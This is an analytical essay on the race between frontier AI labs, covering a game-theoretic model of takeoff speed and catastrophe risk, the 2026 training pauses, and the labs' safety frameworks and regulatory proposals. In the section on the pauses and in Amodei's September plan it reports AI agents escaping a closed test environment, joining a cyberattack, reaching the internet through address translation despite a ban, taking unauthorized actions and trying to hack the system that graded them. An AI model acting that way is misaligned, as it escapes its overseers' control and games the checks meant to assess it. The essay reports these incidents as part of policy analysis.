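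A lab that chooses for itself has two further reasons to hurry. One is the contest for commercial leadership. A single winner takes half the industry's value at the end of the takeoff, and a one-year head start over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. If the labs are tied, arriving one month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.5 percent.

The other reason is what Gan calls the hazard externality: each lab bears only part of the danger its speed adds. When one lab speeds up, it puts all three labs' futures at risk, but it counts only its own loss and ignores the two thirds that fall on its rivals. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if

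value of a month ≥ number of labs × (cost of later profits + gain in odds),

which is 3 × (0.25 + 2.5), or about 8.3 percent. That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

Gan chose the strength of the contest to make labs settle on 50 percent research, which is why the hurdle equals the value of a month at full speed. The match is therefore not evidence that the prize drives real labs. The calculation does show that if the danger is this great, something besides impatience and the externality must be driving such a fast race, because together those two account for a hurdle of only 0.75 percent. Gan attributes the rest to the prize, but a founder's fear of what a rival would do with superintelligence could have the same effect.

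Removing each force in turn gives these results (the 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates):

| What makes labs hurry | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and externality (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

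A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. The share due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap. If the externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the effects of the two forces multiply, so a lab that ignores two thirds of the damage finds every private gain from speed three times as tempting, including the gain in its odds of winning. Removing either force alone would cut the risk by more than half.

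Even a research share of 0.06 percent would let research continue, because compute grows almost 2,900-fold in 69 months. By the end, that share is more than all the compute the labs owned at the beginning. But companies probably wouldn't keep buying chips at this rate for nearly six years while their models barely improved.

A rule that may delay the takeoff by at most 12 months achieves much less. The best such rule takes 30 months and leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. This figure is probably more relevant to a rule that binds only American labs, because their lead over China is less than a year. Gan's common rule also serves the labs' interests rather than the public's. It doesn't account for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would justify more delay, or the benefits of getting better AI sooner, which would justify less.

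### If the danger is smaller

Gan repeats the analysis with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave that figure in 2022 for the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan considers it a cautious, low estimate because the model describes a world where a full-speed takeoff happens.

| | 75% assumed | 25% assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
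| Value of a month at racing speed | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

A common rule still removes most of the risk, but the reduction is now 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the externality explains more of the gap than the prize does. When the assumed risk is below about 12 percent, Gan can explain why labs go past 50 percent research by impatience and the externality alone. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers, 5 to 10 percent, fall in this range, although the respondents weren't asked about a full-speed takeoff. Someone who accepts those estimates has more reason to worry about who bears the harm from an accident than about the winner's reward.

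The length of the takeoff matters less. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, a common rule stretches it to 84 months and leaves a 4 percent risk. But if it lasts less than about 13 months, no prize makes 50 percent research a stable choice, and with the baseline prize, labs would put everything except their safety budget into capabilities.

### When only one lab slows down

Unilateral restraint means that one lab slows down without any promise that its rivals will. Gan holds one lab to a lower research share for the whole takeoff and lets the other two choose what suits them best:

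| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

With the most drastic restraint, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, and most of that drop comes from the lab's own slowdown. Gan assumes that each lab is the source of a third of the hazard, so a lab that nearly stops removes almost a third of it, which alone would lower the risk to about 61 percent. The other 4 points come from rivals, who respond by cutting research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. By Gan's formula, this makes them take about 20 months instead of 18.

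The result would be worse if the danger came from whichever lab was ahead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. A lab that dropped back would then reduce the risk only to the extent that its rivals also slowed down.

Gan's formulas imply that restraint also cuts the lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Even counting its better odds of survival, its expected payoff drops by about a fifth, while each rival's roughly doubles. A lab that cared only about its own payoff would therefore not restrain itself.

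If one lab slows down, its rivals may not. The other two become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be cautious. But they are also in a closer two-way contest, where speed matters more. When one of three labs slows down slightly, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have anyway, and they speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount.

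Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three labs would not hold. At the pace of the common rule, another month of delay is worth 0.25 percent, and each lab would want 8.3 percent before accepting it. But the labs in Gan's model choose their speed once and can't react to each other, so the conclusion applies to simple promises. It is only weak evidence about conditional ones, where each lab slows down for as long as it can see the others doing so.

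### Audits and open publication

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, whose signers promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. If a common rule governed research at the same safety share, the risk would be 4.1 percent. Audits don't slow the race, because a lab gains just as much from arriving early when every lab has passed one.

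Audits could still be well worth having, because a fall from 75 to 53.6 percent is more than one lab achieves by almost stopping. Gan may also overstate how much labs would speed up in response. A lab that spends 75 percent of its compute on capabilities and 25 percent on safety has none left to serve customers. The model leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff, which no real company could ignore. Audits might instead make safety research more productive, in which case Gan finds that faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

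Open publication slows the race in the model. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest ends. Publication also removes the externality. A lab's research moves the shared frontier only a third as far as it would move a private one, so the lab gets a third of the benefit of speed along with its third of the danger. The labs then slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

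This policy works only if labs publish everything immediately. A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and one that keeps its best ideas private is competing again. Gan also leaves out foreign labs, which could read the same papers. An American government that wanted to stay ahead of China would be very unlikely to choose this policy, even if it accepted all the mathematics.

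### The training pauses of 2026

Real labs have held back in 2026, but only for weeks at a time. Even the mildest restraint in Gan's table, a research share of 10 percent, would delay the restrained lab by about ten months.

The first pauses followed security failures. In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), OpenAI then paused training for two weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that some of the company's largest planned training runs were still on hold on 18 August. Ten days later, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

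Anthropic had incidents of its own, in which models took unauthorized actions on the internet during cybersecurity tests. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on unreleased models for several weeks. It also halted outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly halted its own tests. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before going back. Anthropic had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

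OpenAI's new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models and paused training again. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

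These pauses are weak evidence about unilateral restraint. Each lab had a security problem that it needed to fix regardless of what its rivals did, and each decided for itself when it had done enough. There is also no sign that one lab's pause caused the other's, since both had just had incidents. The pauses do show that a frontier lab can interrupt important training without obvious ruin. Anthropic went on to raise $81 billion in November in the largest stock market debut on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

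The pauses were also hard for outsiders to follow. Anthropic disclosed its pause at the end of August, when most of the affected training had already resumed. OpenAI restarted on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, the date given in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that relied on public statements would have believed for three weeks that OpenAI was still paused. That delay is short compared with those in Fudenberg and Koh's examples, but longer than the pause itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, called the summer's changes a good first step. He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just ad hoc decisions.

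### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

Anthropic's next delay was different because, according to Amodei, no incident or suspected incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of data, before developers refine its behavior. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

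Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei presents the company's actions as first steps toward voluntarily following the legislation he proposes.

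*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and the AI Futures Project estimate that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly understates the effect. The two judgments are about different things, since Anthropic may bring its next product to market six weeks late, but its researchers can keep looking for better methods during the pause, which will speed up the training run when it starts.

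The waiting period has a larger effect in the group's model, because it interrupts the loop in which each AI system helps build the next. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and Anthropic hasn't committed to keeping the rule that long.

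Gan's value of a month, 8.3 percent, allows a rough estimate of how much such delays reduce the risk. A four-week delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent if it applied to all three labs, and by less than one percentage point if it applied to only one. A delay of two or three days would lower it by about a fifth of a point even if it applied to all three. The reductions would be smaller still under Gan's lower estimate of the danger. Judged only by the time they gain, Anthropic's steps do very little to reduce the risk.

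The better argument for such steps is that they may change what other labs expect. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, a firm had to be at least 42 percent confident that its rival would follow before it would stop first. If Anthropic's restraint raised OpenAI's confidence from 35 to 45 percent, passing that threshold could matter far more than a few days of delay. But a step is a convincing signal only if a lab that intended to keep racing would be unlikely to take it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third points out that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about the same amount that autumn, so the delay would have set Anthropic back less against OpenAI than it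 appears. Moving more than 100 people off capability work is more persuasive than the delay because it is harder to explain as part of the normal schedule.

Lifland also values the 14-day rule as practice. Anthropic has to decide how different a model must be to count as new, which tasks count as developing a more capable one, and how to keep researchers from using the best tool they have. It is better to find the loopholes in a two-week experiment than under the law Amodei proposes, which would have a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

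## How money and rivals have loosened safety promises

Anthropic announced its November delay eleven days after it went public. The offering raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A lab can therefore slow down soon after selling shares, but money and rivals still affect what it is willing to promise in advance, as the labs' written safety policies show.

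### How commercial pressure reaches a decision

A frontier lab has to order computing power before it knows what it will earn. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October prospectus, reports that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power and had $131 billion on hand before the offering. Even if Anthropic kept every dollar from the offering, its cash would cover only a little over a quarter of those commitments. If it spread them evenly over eight years, for illustration, it would owe about $8 billion a month whether or not it had a new model to sell. Most of that money has to come from customers, who can switch to a rival with a better model.

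Investors were also paying mostly for growth that hadn't happened yet, since the $1.5 trillion valuation was about 190 times Anthropic's annualized cash flow from the first half of 2026. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Hubinger and other employees fear that process most.

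Anthropic, though, had positive cash flow and had spent little of the $141 billion it had raised. It could probably afford a delay of several months, so the pressure comes more from fear of falling behind than from risk of bankruptcy.

Safety work also takes resources that a lab could use to compete. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent. If that overhead applied to all of OpenAI's computing, a rival with the same chips and no monitoring could do a fifth more work.

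Staff who own shares lose money if a delay lowers the share price, which gives them a reason to accept arguments for carrying on. Even so, hundreds of Anthropic employees signed the July statement asking for a slowdown. Coxon, who worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign developers than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

The prospectus is also evidence against the theory that labs talk about extinction to attract investors. Mowshowitz found only a brief mention of existential risk in it and thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company. If talk of extinction attracted investors, the prospectus would probably contain more of it.

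### What the law lets each company put first

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors may therefore give up profit for safety, but nothing requires them to, and only shareholders can sue if they balance these interests badly.

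Much then depends on who chooses the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of them. The seven founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

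OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. When it took this form in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security, which is stricter than a duty to balance the two. However, OpenAI's Charter says its mission requires it to be at the cutting edge, so directors who cared only about the mission could still decide to keep up with a rival. OpenAI had not gone public when Anthropic did, but Reuters reported in October 2025 that it was preparing an offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion.

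Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation with no such public purpose. Alphabet's directors could still defend a delay as good for shareholders in the long run. Google can also pay for AI out of its advertising profits, so it depends less on its next model than the other two companies do.

All three companies could therefore legally put safety first in a particular decision. Any promise to do so would be in their voluntary safety frameworks, which they can rewrite.

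### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, set out what the company would do if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic would have to protect the model against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. If it couldn't do this at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training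 of any model at least as capable until the required security was ready. If it couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

This promise was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic had not yet defined the safeguards for the more dangerous levels. Anthropic also said in a footnote that it might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

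In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't commit to the second list on its own. It promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress into one:

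- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

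The 2025 policy required Anthropic to stop unless it could show that continuing was safe, with an exception if its rivals were reckless. Since February, Anthropic has been allowed to continue unless it has good evidence about its rivals, so doubt now favors continuing rather than stopping. In a close race where at least one competitor is careless or secretive, neither policy requires Anthropic to stop.

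Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that rivals already create, its board and the trust must both approve. In some cases outside reviewers must see an almost complete version of the report and may publish their criticisms. Anthropic later added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but this doesn't commit it to any action.

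### Competition or measurement?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

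Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. Third, a single company may be unable to provide the safeguards the most dangerous models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

Measuring a model's danger is hard, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Under the old policy, a company that couldn't measure the danger had to assume its model was dangerous. Ambiguous tests would therefore have led to more pauses, which hurt a company mainly because its rivals don't pause too. Anthropic also needed government help with safeguards that no company can build alone, but without competitors it could have waited for that help.

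In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because it expected competition to make keeping it harmful.

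A different explanation is that Anthropic's leaders came to want a pause less. That would fit Amodei's opposition to a pause and Zarkesh's account of the company's changing aims. It is also compatible with the official reasons, because someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon is less willing to accept a promise that could stop work indefinitely.

Competition doesn't obviously explain every change. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards for the first time and also narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against employees with sophisticated access. It argued that people trying to make weapons were more likely to bypass a public model's safeguards than to steal the model. This technical argument could be right whatever rivals do. But a company in less of a hurry might have delayed the model and kept the standard.

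Under the new policy, Anthropic's promises to delay depend on the definition of "highly capable". The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI assistance plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of AI progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times the historical rate covers only benchmark tasks, so it isn't directly comparable. But it suggests that Anthropic may already be so close to the threshold that its own executives would have to judge whether the promises apply.

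### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two capability thresholds in each area. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough.

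Under a section on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may adjust only if:

- the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove this.

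OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected system increases the danger for everyone and limits how much good OpenAI's own precautions can do. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the framework came out. Its conditions make the clause harder to abuse than critics might fear. But in ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce publicly when that affects the result.

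The promise to halt got its first real test in 2026. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and it paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and described its safeguards. OpenAI had released Astra by 4 September (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

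The framework slowed OpenAI down, and there is no sign that the company used its clause about rivals. But OpenAI wrote the Critical standard under pressure to release the model, then judged for itself whether it had met that standard. The framework had said that OpenAI expected to update the rules before any model reached this level, and the company was still rewriting them on 18 August. Within three weeks of the September announcement, OpenAI's new controls had failed and it had paused training again.

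### Google DeepMind and the frameworks compared

Google DeepMind published its first *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and the latest version in April 2026. The framework defines critical capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further precautions. An internal body must approve a written safety case before Google widely releases a model, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Google acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

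The April update added an earlier set of warning levels and a higher security standard. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement overall, but with a thin governance section and limited outside accountability. Google faces the same competitors as Anthropic, so competition doesn't inevitably lead a lab to loosen its rules. But tightening a rule has little effect on a lab's business until the rule blocks a product.

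| Framework | What triggers a stop | Does it depend on rivals? | Who decides | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Required security isn't ready for a dangerous model | Only as an exception | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside review of procedures about once a year |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A highly capable model, plus a clear lead or strong evidence that rivals are safe | Yes | The same two; board and trust must also approve if the case rests on rivals' risks | Outside reviewers if a highly capable model's report is heavily redacted, or if the trust asks |
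| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical capability without a standard for safeguards | Safeguards may fall if a rival's are weaker | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | Outside evaluators when OpenAI thinks it necessary |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No approved safety case (blocks wide release) | Full security benefit needs industry adoption | Internal governance body | Mostly Google itself |

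Each company decides whether it has kept its own promise, and it can change the promise. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A rival deciding whether to slow down could not safely rely on terms that might change the next month.

Labs have also withdrawn promises unrelated to capability thresholds. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that once banned military uses of their models and gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026. They probably did so partly to compete for defense contracts and partly because some executives now believe democracies need military AI. Anthropic kept some limits and lost work at the Defense Department because of them.

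### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It also says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

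The signers have little else in common. They include Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who want to slow AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns to speed it up under the name Beff Jezos. Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to the slant of the AI Impacts survey, signed too. A few signers run AI companies. The organizers say Anthropic's rivals are racing as well, but only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

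The documents support the charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges. It is unfair to say that it made the February revision "quietly", because it explained the change in a long public post. The charge that Anthropic is racing fits the business plan that Mowshowitz found in the prospectus. The complaint about regulation is harder to judge, since a law that binds every lab could both benefit Anthropic and make people safer.

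Anthropic defends its position on the pledges as it did in February, arguing that pausing alone could leave the world less safe and that admitting this is better than keeping a promise it might not be able to honor. Amodei defended the wider strategy of a race to the top in an essay on 30 November, twelve days after the statement was published. Both sides could be right, because these arguments are about whether Anthropic is better than the alternatives, while the statement is about whether the company is safe.

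The February argument is a weaker answer to the complaint about branding. Amodei says Anthropic's responsible practices help it recruit, and anyone who joined because of the promise to pause has a fair grievance, even if Anthropic was right to withdraw that promise.

### When every lab waits for the others

A safety promise that depends on what rivals do can make sense for an individual lab. If the others will carry on even if it stops, a lab that stops gives up revenue and influence, and in Gan's model it achieves less than a third of what a common rule would. A promise to stop only if others are careful too is easier to keep and therefore more believable.

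Suppose three labs all adopt Anthropic's two conditions. They are only a few months apart, so none has a clear lead and the first condition applies to none of them. The second applies to a lab only when it has strong evidence that both of the others are safe. If none of the labs is safe, all three can keep their promises without slowing down. If all three were already safe, the same promises would help keep them that way. As in a stag hunt, the labs could stay in either situation, and the promises don't help them move from the unsafe one to the safe one.

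One lab acting alone wouldn't be enough to change this. If Lab A became safe without waiting for the others, Lab B would still be waiting for Lab C, and Lab C for Lab B. When each lab waits for all the others, all but one have to act without waiting, which means one lab out of two, or four out of five.

A clause like OpenAI's could lead labs to keep weakening their safeguards if every lab had one and underestimated its rivals' safeguards. Suppose two labs both have safeguards worth 10 points, but each sees only part of what the other does and underestimates it by 20 percent. Each rates the other at 8 and lowers its own safeguards to just above that. Each then rates the other at about 6.4 and cuts again. After five rounds both are at about 3.3, though each believed at every step that it was the safer of the two. OpenAI's requirement to confirm a rival's weakness rigorously is meant to prevent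 such mistakes, so it matters more than the promise to stay ahead of the rival.

The condition that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk has a similar weakness. If five labs each lower their safeguards and each adds one percentage point of risk, each can call its own contribution small, even though together they have added five percentage points.

Labs can break the circle by making promises that depend on what rivals have signed instead of what they have already done. Each lab could agree to stop once all the others had signed the same agreement. Nobody would have to stop first, because the last signature would bind them all at once. Neither Anthropic's July policy nor OpenAI's 2025 framework contains such a promise.

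## What lab leaders propose and what an agreement would need

Before labs can sign an agreement, someone has to specify what it would limit. In January 2026 the heads of two labs said they would prefer to slow down together, but didn't say how. By early December OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a proposal, and Anthropic had published its objections to OpenAI's.

### From Davos to November

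At the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause provided that all his rivals joined it. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but Fudenberg and Koh also quote him as saying that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

These answers don't show whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In both games, the players would rather stop together than race together, so a leader in either could honestly say yes. The games differ in whether a lab that was sure its rivals would stop would also stop, even if it could continue in secret.

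In June, Amodei complained mostly about governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello. In September he asked the labs themselves to slow down. He still thought a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when the models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". One of the two reasons he gave for changing his mind was that recursive self-improvement had begun.

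The other was the cyberattack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei was struck that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he thinks an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He also asked every frontier lab to act as if the incident had happened to it, since Anthropic and others had experienced milder ones.

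The forecast is Amodei's own guess, but the incident does answer what he had asked about earlier calls for a pause. He had wanted to know what anyone would do with the extra time, and researchers now have misaligned agents to study. A less generous but compatible reading is that a slowdown also suits a company that is ahead, because limiting everyone's progress tends to preserve their ranking.

The September plan had three steps, which Amodei said need not happen strictly in order:

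1. Each frontier lab takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Other leaders have supported parts of this. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis had given his conditional yes at Davos. Musk, who has the longest record of support, signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but he announced his own lab, xAI, that July.

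OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Constantin points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

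Anthropic has proposed an outline for a federal law. Amodei wants it to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. A lab would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step, as well as a public release. He also wants states to be able to set stricter rules, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Companies usually prefer a single set of rules and protection from lawsuits, so the proposal is less convenient for Anthropic than a law that provided them.

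### Who doesn't want to slow down

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Musk both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but it doesn't limit how fast labs can develop AI. At the signing, Zuckerberg spoke about layers of auditing and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Those are reasons to test a model well, but a lab can do that and still move as fast as it can. An agreement that left out Meta and xAI would leave two American labs free to catch up.

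The clearest resistance comes from the White House. President Trump promised that month not to "stifle" AI, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he told reporters AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, presented the accord as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". It also reports a remark by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that trust and innovation don't conflict. Huang has an obvious interest in that view, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips if labs had to limit their computing power. Investors in labs do too, if they are paying for growth.

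These people could be right even though they have a stake in the outcome. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that delay wouldn't make AI safer, has no reason to give up cures and economic growth for a delay. They can still accept audits, which cost little and catch ordinary failures. This may be why audits are the only measure all six companies have agreed to.

### Four things a rule could limit

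| Rule | What a lab may not do | What somebody has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Spend more than a set amount of computing power on AI research | How the lab divides its chips between uses |
| Waiting period | Use a new model to build stronger ones for 60 to 90 days | Which models are new, and what staff use them for |
| Safety-based rule | Train or deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable | How dangerous the model is |
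| Perplexity limit | Train a model that predicts text better than a set score | The model's score on a fixed text |

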